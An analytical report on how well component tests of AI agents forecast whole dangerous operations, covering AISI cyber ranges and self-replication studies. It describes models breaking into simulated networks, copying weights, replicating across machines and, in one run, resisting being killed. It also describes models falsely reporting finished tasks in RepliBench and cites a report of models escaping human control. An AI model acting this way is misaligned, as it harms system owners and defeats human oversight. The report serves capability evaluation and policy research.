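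A newer result allows a slightly better check. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) reported that their system, which used a DeepSeek model, completed 416 of the 507 required items (82.1%) on the hard set, including every item in 4 of the 40 projects. The projects had 12.7 items on average, and 0.821 to the power of 12.7 is about 8%, so the product rule predicts about three complete projects. Scores also varied between projects about as much as they would if every item failed independently (a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with an expected 11), so failures don't seem to have clustered much in particular projects. The sample is still small, and four successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

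Failures did cluster in some projects. One project required specific language models that were unavailable, so the agent also failed the items that depended on them and completed only 54% of the list. More often, the agent left out work that usually comes late in a project. In 16 projects, it failed to repeat experiments or test its results statistically, and in eight it skipped experiments that would have shown how much each part of a method contributed.

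These omissions make a study less reliable but don't prevent an agent from finishing it, whereas a wrong password would stop an intruder. The benchmark's strict score measures whether an agent completed the whole checklist, but a harmful operation might succeed with several items missing. The item scores also come from full projects, so they show how failures combine within a project but not whether the agents would have done better on each item alone.

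In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on each stage of a project separately and then on the whole project. It begins with videos of fruit flies whose neurons scientists have switched on with light, and ends with a statistical test of whether this changed how the flies walk. In between, the agent has to write software that tracks each fly, locates 21 points on its body, and detects when it is walking and when each leg touches the ground. The agents that took both tests were Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced both.

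Neither agent ever passed the tracking stage when it was tested alone, so the component tests correctly predicted that the whole project would fail. But tracking was not the only problem. When Horstmann and colleagues inserted correct tracking data into the software that the agents had built for the whole project, the final statistical stage still failed in all six trials (three per agent). When they inserted correct results for every earlier stage, the final stage passed in three of the six. Tested alone, Claude Code had passed the final stage in all three trials and Codex in one.

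Bad inputs from earlier stages therefore explain many of the failures at the end, but the agents also did worse on individual stages when these were part of a larger job. Horstmann and colleagues could grade some stages independently of earlier results, including locating points on the flies' bodies. Both agents mostly passed this stage when it was the only task, but they passed it only once in six attempts at the whole project.

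The agents' files show some of the reasons. For two of the stages, nearly half of the models that agents trained during the whole project broke the required format, so the researchers couldn't evaluate them. Agents didn't make these mistakes when they worked on one stage at a time with the same instructions. They also put less effort into each stage when they had to complete the whole project. For example, Claude Code trained its models for fewer rounds, and Codex left out a technique that it had used in every separate test of that stage.

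Giving agents a list of the stages didn't help them complete the project. In another version of the test, where they received only the raw data and the scientific goal and had to work out the stages themselves, they failed the final stage every time, as they had with full instructions. With three trials per agent, the exact success rates are uncertain, but the results are strong evidence that an agent can know the parts of a project and be able to do several of them, yet still do them badly as part of the whole.

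### Failing a step and never reaching it

In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures came before the step the task was meant to test. The agent had to find a value in a simulated network, carry out some other actions and then use the value. It found the value in 6 of 15 runs and completed the task in 5 of those 6.

The researchers noticed that in failed runs the agent kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring others. To test whether this caused the failures, they gave the agent a hint about which kind of service was which. For comparison, they also ran the same task with an equally long message that contained nothing useful. Across 87 pairs of runs, the hint raised the share of runs that found the value from 66% to 95%, and the share that completed the task from 64% to 94%.

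They then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. It found the value in 99% of runs with the uninformative message, and the hint reduced this to 79%. But only 36% of all runs that found the value went on to complete the task, compared with 98% for the older model. An evaluator who retested the new model only on finding the value, where the old one usually failed, and assumed it would still complete the rest 98% of the time would have predicted a success rate of about 97%. The actual rate with the uninformative message was 44%, lower than the older model's. The researchers don't know why the newer model failed at the later steps.

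A task can also miss the ability it is supposed to measure. In another experiment in the same study, the researchers wanted to see what agents do when an action produces an unclear result twice in a row. In 20 runs, this never happened, usually because the agent switched strategies after the first unclear result. The agents completed 18 of the runs, but this success rate is no evidence about the behaviour the researchers wanted to compare.

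Sometimes the list of component tasks is wrong. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, asked agents to move through an isolated copy of a company network and read a protected file. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own plan of 20 tasks and completed 19. It failed to obtain an administrator's login details, which the plan treated as necessary for reaching the file, but it found another way in and read the file. In a different run on the same network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 tasks but never reached the file. Both runs would have counted as failures if an evaluator had required every task, and as successes if the pass mark had been 75% of tasks.

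Mamun and colleagues also measured how much an expert's plan helps. GPT-5.1 completed all nine tasks when given a fixed list. It completed 6 of 13 when it made its own plan, and 2 of 10 when it also had to gather all the information about the network. The tasks differed in each case, so the completion rates aren't strictly comparable, and the published figures come from the best of several runs. They still suggest that component tests can miss a weakness in planning, because the tester has already decided what the agent should do next. In the neuroscience project, by contrast, a list of stages made no difference to the final result.

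### What makes estimates too low or too high

Estimates from parts can be too low if they ignore repeated attempts, especially when an agent doesn't have to start again after each failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what testers can conclude when an agent fails every test under DeepMind's milestone method. Suppose an agent fails all ten tries at each of four pieces. An agent with an 8.8% success rate on every piece would produce this record 2.5% of the time, so testers can't confidently rule out success rates up to about that level. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can show that its chance of completing the whole stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt means one try at one piece. If the agent keeps its progress, they can show this for only ten attempts.

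Even these limits depend on assumptions that the tests don't check. The operation must have no other routes, and the agent must never be more likely to complete a piece during the real operation than from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that meeting this second condition on average isn't enough, because successes can cluster. If an agent can do every piece on 10% of networks and none on the rest, multiplying its success rates for two pieces gives 1%, but its real success rate is 10%.

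A small budget can also make the end-to-end task look harder than it is, even when it hardly affects the component score. Without the $10 limit, Opus 4.6's score on the CyberGym-E2E repair test rose only from 84% to 86%, but the share of tasks in which it both found and repaired a flaw rose from 38% to 63%. Opus 4.5 also did better with more money, and a second attempt with feedback on why the first had failed then raised its success rate from 34% to 41%. The success rates under the $10 limit therefore understate what both models can do.

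Component tests also overstate what an agent can do when they provide help it wouldn't have in a real operation, such as a prepared starting state, a list of steps, or a score that shows whether its work is improving. In the neuroscience study, agents wrote software to locate points on the flies' bodies, using labelled data and a clear measure of accuracy. In all 11 trials where they made more than one version, the last was better than the first. When they wrote software to track the flies, they had to judge the quality of their own work. In four of the eight trials with more than one version, the one they submitted was worse than their first. Success on tasks with a built-in score is therefore weaker evidence about operations where nobody tells the agent how well it is doing.

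Estimates are also too high when the parts compete for the same money, time or attention, as they did when agents trained their models less thoroughly in the full neuroscience project. Whether estimates are too high or too low overall can change from one generation of models to the next. On CyberGym-E2E, three of the four older models in the table did worse than the product of their scores on the parts, and all three newer models did better. An evaluator who had based a correction on the older models would probably have lowered the newer models' estimates, which were already too low.

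## Did scores on single steps give warning of complete network intrusions?

Network intrusion is a good test of whether component results give early warning, because AISI has tested many of the same models on short hacking tasks and on whole simulated networks. Models began to solve the hardest short tasks about a year before any model completed a network, but scores on those tasks gave little indication of when that would happen. By the time one model could complete a network in most of its runs, the short tasks had become too easy to tell the strongest models apart.

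### The stages of an intrusion

A model from Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The intruder studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares tools (weaponization), gets them to the target (delivery) and uses a weakness to run them (exploitation). The intruder then secures lasting access (installation), sets up a way to send instructions to the target (command and control) and carries out the attack's goal, such as copying data (actions on objectives).

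In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used these stages to decide which component tests Google DeepMind should run. They studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, meaning stages that take attackers a lot of time, effort or expertise. They used records of past breaches and asked experts to compare how demanding different stages had been in historical cases. If AI makes a demanding stage easy, more people can carry out the whole attack, whereas help with a stage that was already easy changes little.

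The researchers then picked 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks that test the bottleneck skills. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: 6 of the 10 easiest, 4 of the 28 medium tasks and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and 30% of those on writing malware, but only 11% of those on gathering information and 6% of those on exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't give attackers a breakthrough. Component tests are good at ruling out capabilities in this way.

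However, the stage that takes the most resources for human attackers isn't necessarily the one where an AI agent fails most often. Many of Gemini's failures had little to do with any particular stage, and an analysis of human attackers' resources would not have predicted them. It made simple mistakes in typing commands, or kept trying small variations on an approach that wasn't working. Such weaknesses can stop an agent at any stage, and they do more damage in a long operation than in a short task.

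### From half a network to a hardened one

AISI's short suite has 96 self-contained tasks that cover skills such as attacking websites and reverse-engineering programs. AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can combine such skills. The best known range is "The Last Ones", a company network of about 20 machines in which AISI planted an exploitable route. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

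Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and completed 3 of its 10 runs. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the range. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computing sections of that range, so its failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

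In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company that does commercially sensitive research. It has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find a way through that the range's builders didn't intend. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early.

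Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of cyber risk.

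The conditions of the test limit what follows from it:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. This is reasonable in a test of what a model can do, but members of the public would not get the same performance.
- The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, so the models didn't have to avoid detection by people or keep their access while someone tried to remove them.
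- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search through.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also start after the intruder has gained access to the network, in their case by design. They have no active defenders either, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Each range is therefore a very large component task rather than a whole intrusion. It covers most of the later stages but not the initial break-in. AISI plans to test Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, to separate the ability to break in from the ability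 to carry out the later stages.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the centre also considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that in July 2026, three months after the first completed range, OpenAI models acted outside human control and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

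### How much lead time was there?

The lead time depends on which result an observer treats as the warning.

| Warning | Full demonstration | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| First success on expert-level short tasks, about April 2025 | First completion of The Last Ones, April 2026 | About 12 months |
| Opus 4.6, which gets halfway through The Last Ones, comes out in February 2026 | First completion of The Last Ones, April 2026 | About 2 months |
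| First completion of The Last Ones, April 2026 | First completion of Cooling Tower, May 2026 | About 1 month |
| First completion of The Last Ones, April 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra completes Zero Energy in tests on 10–13 November 2026 | About 7 months |

The second lead time starts from a model's release. AISI may have needed some weeks after that to test the model, so anyone who relied on the test results may have had less time. The date in May is when AISI published its post, which was Wednesday, 13 May, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

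Only the first row of the table measures the time from a component result to a completed range. Twelve months might be long enough for governments to prepare, but the warning was vague. In April 2025, an observer knew that a model had solved a few very hard exercises, but couldn't tell from that result whether a model would complete a network in one year or five. By April 2026, when Mythos Preview was succeeding on 73% of expert-level tasks, it was already completing the range.

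The step counts from The Last Ones were a closer measure of the ability in question, but they gave at most two months' notice. That is very little time for one government to act, and even less for several to agree on what a result means. Cooling Tower gave about five weeks' notice. Anyone who took Mythos Preview's failure there as a sign of safety would have been wrong, because a later version of the same model succeeded, with no new model release.

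Step counts on Zero Energy gave the public no early warning, because models solved the range the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol had been available since July, so having the range ready then might have given up to four months' warning. The public instead learned of Sol's failures and the Astra models' successes on the same day. A range can give early warning only if it is ready while models still fail it, and AISI needed five months to build and secure this one.

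### What a forecast from the short tasks would have predicted

A trend in component scores could still be useful for forecasting. AISI uses its short suite to estimate time horizons, as METR does for software tasks. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either the eight-month or the 4.7-month trend predicted.

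Mythos Preview completed 30% of its runs of The Last Ones in April 2026. By a rough calculation, a forecast based on this trend could have put that about one to two years later. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. Assuming a constant failure rate, it would succeed 30% of the time on tasks of about 86 minutes. The Last Ones is about 14 times as long, so the time horizon would have to double nearly four times for a model to complete 30% of its runs. That would have happened in about March 2027 if the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, or in 2028 if it doubled every eight months.

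Some of this error comes from the starting point. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out, and AISI gave models far more computation on the ranges than on the short tasks. A careful forecaster would have allowed for both, but would have had to guess by how much. The forecast also put the capability too far in the future, which would lead anyone relying on it for a conditional halt to miss the capability's arrival. AISI made its faster estimate internally in February but published it only in May, after two models had completed the range.

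### Do the step counts fit a constant failure rate?

The Last Ones also allows a check of the constant-failure-rate model. With a success rate of p per step, an agent completes all 32 steps with probability p³², and the average number of steps it completes is

p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs. If it had the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps, that chance would have to be about 96.3% to produce a 30% completion rate, and it would complete about 18 steps per run on average. The observed average was 22. The gap is clearer in the failed runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in all ten, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps each, compared with the 12 or so that a constant failure rate predicts.

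Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a p of about 95.3% and a completion rate of about 22%, but it completed none of its ten runs. Both models therefore got further into the network than would be expected from their completion rates.

A bottleneck late in the chain would produce this pattern. In an extreme case, an agent that always completed the first 16 steps and always failed at the seventeenth would average 16 completed steps and never finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports something similar for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. But as AISI notes, such a record doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long operation going.

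Ten runs are also too few to reject a constant failure rate. A model with a true completion rate of 22% would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time. A model with a constant failure rate and an average of 22 steps would complete 46% of its runs on average, but three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is 7% to 65% for a model that completes three of ten runs, and 0% to 31% for one that completes none.

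The same problem affects comparisons between models. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had been equally likely to complete the range, and three of their 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would come from the same model about one time in five. The rise from 3 to 6 completions between the two Mythos checkpoints is even weaker evidence, since equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. A state could reasonably dispute a finding based on a few successes in ten on statistical grounds. It could not do so for Zero Energy, because a model with a 50% completion rate would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

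Comparing the two older ranges gives a much stronger test. The newer Mythos checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 60% of runs, which implies a success rate of 98.4% per step. At that rate, it would complete all seven steps of Cooling Tower about 89% of the time. It completed only 3 of 10 runs, and a result that low would have a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 if the prediction were right. Even if the model's true completion rate on The Last Ones were 26%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the probability would be about 0.4%.

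A model's success rate varies from step to step because some steps are much harder than others. A seven-step attack can be harder than one with 32 steps. Counting steps is therefore a poor measure of how close a model is to finishing an attack, unless the evaluator knows where the hard steps are.

### When the budget ends the run

The step counts can also be explained without a bottleneck. The constant-rate model assumes that a run ends with a mistake, but an agent on a range can often try again. Its run may end only when it reaches its limit on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The number of steps completed then depends partly on how many tokens the agent uses per step.

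An agent that makes steady progress but runs out of tokens at about step 16 on every attempt will average about 16 steps and never complete the range. An agent that always gets stuck at step 17 will have about the same average. A larger token budget would let the first agent finish but might not help the second.

AISI found that models kept making progress on The Last Ones up to the limit of 100 million tokens per run, and it expected Mythos Preview to improve beyond that. Paying for more tokens wouldn't be a serious obstacle for an attacker. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. Failure at 100 million tokens therefore doesn't rule out success by an attacker willing to spend a few hundred dollars.

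Giving a model a larger computing budget is one way to elicit its capabilities, and this has become more important as models have learned to make use of long runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the testing company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies this effect by reusing data from The Last Ones, grouping its 32 steps into nine milestones and recording when each run reaches them. Researchers can then see how far a model would have got with a smaller budget, but not with a larger one.

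AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on the short suite, a fortieth of the limit on the ranges. It does this to keep results comparable over time and accepts that the scores understate what models can do. The effect can be large on a single task. Six tasks in the suite take human experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit, so its earlier failure on that task was due to the token limit rather than a lack of skill.

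AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on Zero Energy, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The Astra models did outperform Sol under AISI's conditions, but some of the gap may be due to how much each model can do with a fixed budget.

### Component tests that have become too easy

AISI's suite of short tasks is saturated, meaning that the strongest models score close to the maximum. The newer Mythos checkpoint solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't tell from the suite how quickly the model's reliability falls on longer tasks. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate time horizons.

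The test stops distinguishing between models in the range where small improvements make the most difference to a long operation. If evaluators run each of the six tasks five times, a model with a true success rate of 97% will get a perfect score about 40% of the time, but it would complete 32 independent steps at that rate only 38% of the time.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, reused a set of capture-the-flag tasks from an earlier experiment with people. The participants had up to eight hours and the help of leading chatbots from August 2025, but almost none solved the harder tasks. The researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Code, an agent running on the Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained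 no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only when a process froze.

Opus 4.6 had a perfect record on RAND's tasks, but it averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones and never completed it. An agency that had issued a halt finding because of the perfect record would have raised a false alarm, at least about Opus 4.6 under AISI's conditions. It would have been right to predict from the same record that some model would soon complete the range, since Mythos Preview did so about two months after Opus 4.6 came out. However, RAND published its results in June, so in practice they confirmed this change after it had happened.

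Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target system. In a component test, this is a fault in the set-up, because the second model doesn't start from a clean state. It also resembles a real danger, since an organisation that hasn't fully cleaned up after one attack may be easier to attack again.

Even before a short suite saturates, models with equal scores on it can perform differently on a range. On 70 of AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, but on the ranges it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell behind Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on The Last Ones. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges to test on. Still, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both downloadable models, did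 worse on the long operations than their short-task scores would suggest, which is the pattern a composition gap would produce.

Irregular, which tests models for several AI companies, has tried to build a test that falls between short tasks and whole networks. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes models that write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to put such tasks in order or recover from their own errors. The benchmark of the same name consists of scenarios with several phases, in which some actions depend on others. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* likewise describes GPT-5.5 as able to find flaws and write code that exploits them, but weak at "deciding", which Axios calls the hardest part of hacking.

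Scores have risen more gradually on CyScenarioBench than on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on CyScenarioBench of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and GPT-6 Astra had 11 out of 11. A forecaster with only the Zero Energy results would have seen no progress until a model succeeded every time, while CyScenarioBench scores could distinguish a model that was partway to succeeding from one that was far from it.

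GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of Irregular's 22 single-skill challenges at least once. That count overstates its reliability, but a better model could score only slightly higher. On Irregular's hardest test, which requires models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Some component tests are therefore still hard enough to show progress, but a model that fails them can evidently still complete a hardened range.

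A saturated component test also can't help rule a capability out, because models no longer fail it. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company had judged public hacking benchmarks to be "totally saturated" by the end of 2025, a few months before a model first completed a range. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has an interest in saying that existing tests are inadequate, but AISI and RAND have reached similar conclusions about their own tests.

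Both organisations want ranges in which defenders detect the intruder and respond. These would cover the largest gap in the present evidence, but Sperisen and colleagues point out that they cost more to build and that the result depends on the defenders' skill. Results would be harder to interpret, because a model could fail against one security team and succeed against another on the same network. A treaty triggered by such a test would have to specify the defenders as well as the attack.

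## Did tests of the parts of self-replication give warning of full replication?

Autonomous replication has no agreed end point, unlike an attack on a simulated network, where the people who build the network decide what the intruder has to reach. Since December 2024, several research groups have announced that AI systems can copy themselves, but each group left a different part of the work to the system. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of component tests for replication, and even the best models failed some of the tasks. Most of the demonstrations succeeded by avoiding those tasks, so whether RepliBench gave warning of full replication depends on which of these workarounds count as full replication.

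### What RepliBench tests

AISI used a modified fault tree to divide replication into four abilities. An agent has to obtain its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from wherever its developer keeps them. It has to obtain resources, meaning money or computers. It has to install itself on those computers. Finally, it has to persist, which means keeping access to the computers and staying out of human control. AISI divided these abilities further into pieces small enough to test, which produced 20 families of tasks.

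In one task, the agent opens an account with a simulated cloud provider and passes email and text message checks. In another, it has to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a forged identity card to pass a "know your customer" check, which banks use to confirm a customer's identity. Other tasks involve copying model weights past security measures of varying strength, or building a system to control a network of machines. One family of tasks, Recursive Replication, is close to a small version of full replication. The agent has to install working copies of itself across a network, and the test checks whether a copy can do the same.

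AISI tested seven models and counted a task as passed if at least one of ten tries succeeded. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families. By the retry formula, a 50% score on a single task corresponds to a success rate of about 6.7% per try.

That is a low bar, and its implications for the whole operation depend on whether the agent can retry. Suppose replication had four required pieces and an agent succeeded at each 6.7% of the time. With one try at each piece, it would complete the operation about once in 50,000 attempts. With up to ten tries at each, it would do so about once in 16. A real agent could probably retry some pieces but not others. A cloud provider may let a customer resubmit a form, but a company that catches a model copying its own weights is unlikely to let it try again.

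Models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as renting a suitable computer or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get weights past realistic defences or to set up a lasting deployment from scratch. AISI expected the identity-check scores to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the tests.

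As AISI acknowledges, success on every task wouldn't guarantee that an agent could replicate, and failure is evidence that it couldn't only if AISI divided replication into the right tasks. This condition became important when agents in later studies obtained computers without money or an identity check.

### When a model avoids the task

Models may have failed some RepliBench tasks for reasons other than a lack of ability. AISI saw models report that they had finished a task when they had taken no action. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Others skipped a key part of a task that seemed ethically dubious, or stopped early despite instructions not to.

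Allowing ten tries gives some protection against avoidance. A model that avoids a task in half its runs still makes about five genuine attempts. But extra tries don't help if the model avoids the task every time.

Open refusals are easier to deal with, because evaluators can count them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) of Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asked models to break into a computer and install a working copy of a model there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12, which is 15% of all runs but 33% of those in which it cooperated. For Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese open-weight model, the success rates were 7% and 19%.

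The higher figure is the better estimate of what a model can do, since anyone with an open-weight model can train the refusals out of it. Evaluators can't make the same correction for the quieter behaviour that AISI described, because a half-finished solution looks much the same whether the model couldn't finish it or could have but didn't.

### Copying with the access supplied

In March 2025, a month before RepliBench appeared, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) reported that AI systems could already copy themselves. The researchers, at Fudan University, put 32 models into the same scaffold and gave each ten tries. Eleven succeeded at least once. The two best each succeeded in seven tries, and a model small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded in three.

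Each agent began in a container, a walled-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The prompt told it to replicate itself and gave it the address of a login service and a working ID and password. When the agent logged in, the service opened a second container on the same physical server. The agent then had to copy its weights and software to the new container and start the model and the agent program there. Pan and colleagues gave it no instructions for these steps and deliberately left some of the necessary packages off the list of software to install. An attempt counted as a success if the copy was running and responded to a greeting.

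The study did test whether agents could put the steps together. They wrote their own plans and revised them when something went wrong, and Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, overcame about 90% of the obstacles it met. But the study defined self-replication as copying to a device that the system already has access to, so the test began after the hardest parts of obtaining resources were over.

Pan and colleagues contrast their result with tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which leading models could do only a few of the component tasks. The models in the Fudan study ranked well below those companies' models on public leaderboards, yet they completed a task described as end-to-end. Pan and colleagues suggest that the companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities.

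Another possible explanation is that the companies' components were harder. Google DeepMind's agents had to use Google's real cloud platform, and OpenAI's test included a Bitcoin wallet, whereas the Fudan agents had to use a password they already had. In one respect the Fudan task was more demanding, because the agent had to copy its own system rather than just install another model. Only a test that gave the same agents both sets of tasks could separate the two explanations. Until someone runs such a test, the disagreement shows that a whole operation made of easy components can be easier than a single realistic component.

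An earlier paper from the same university, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported success rates above 50% for two models. A forum post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, gives the rates as 50% and 90% and argues that the work had statistical gaps.

The 2025 study also includes a little evidence on persistence. In a separate run, Pan and colleagues told an agent to prevent its process from being killed, and it installed a program that restarted it whenever the researchers shut it down. This is weak evidence of whether a copy could survive a determined search, because there was only one run and the researchers made only a simple attempt to stop the agent.

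### Breaking in before copying

Palisade's study, published in May 2026, added the break-in that the Fudan study had left out. The agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to get login details, take control of the machine and install a model there. A run counted as a success once the new copy answered requests.

The table shows where three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus had difficulty. It gives the number of runs that reached each point, excluding runs in which the model refused.

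| Point reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the copied model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 2–18% and 65–90%, are far apart. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an outside commentator identifies this increase as the new part of the work.

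A test of the break-in alone would have shown no improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, because Opus 4 already broke in every time. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights, which are a very large file. Opus 4.5 mostly solved that problem but usually failed at the last step, where only 6 of the 26 models it started answered a request. An evaluator who had tracked only the moving of the weights would have expected a much larger improvement in full replication than occurred.

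Tests of the whole pipeline did not always give much warning either. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, failed in all 85 runs where it cooperated, which rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 3.5% under those conditions. GPT-5.4 came out four months later and succeeded a third of the time.

For the open-weight models, Air and colleagues split the work between two agents so that neither would fill its context window. One agent broke in and was then supposed to launch the other to do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 runs but launched the second agent in only 15 of them. The largest loss therefore came at the handoff between the two parts of the task, which testing either part separately would not have revealed. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B launched the second agent in 27 of the 28 runs in which it took control, and its overall success rate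 was 33%, though it used a different scaffold.

Agents could also skip a milestone on a second target. The list put logging in to the machine before taking control of it, but the flaw in that application let agents run commands directly. As a result, 107 runs ended with control of the machine, while only 90 passed through the login.

### Whose weights were they?

Opus 4.6's 81% is how often it copied Qwen3.5-122B. It didn't copy itself because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights and the agent reached Claude over the internet. Qwen would have to do any later copying. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked the next target, which had a different kind of flaw, they succeeded 9% of the time. Air and colleagues included the Claude and GPT models to estimate what open-weight models might achieve once they catch up.

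The Qwen models did copy themselves, and their copies could repeat the process. In one experiment, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then reached a machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

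Copies multiply only if each one produces, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. If a copy makes k attempts in its lifetime and each succeeds with probability p, it produces an average of kp working copies. The number of copies therefore grows if each makes at least two attempts at a success rate of 81%, four at 33%, or twelve at 9%. Each replication in Palisade's tests took between 30 and 60 minutes, so twelve attempts might fit into half a day.

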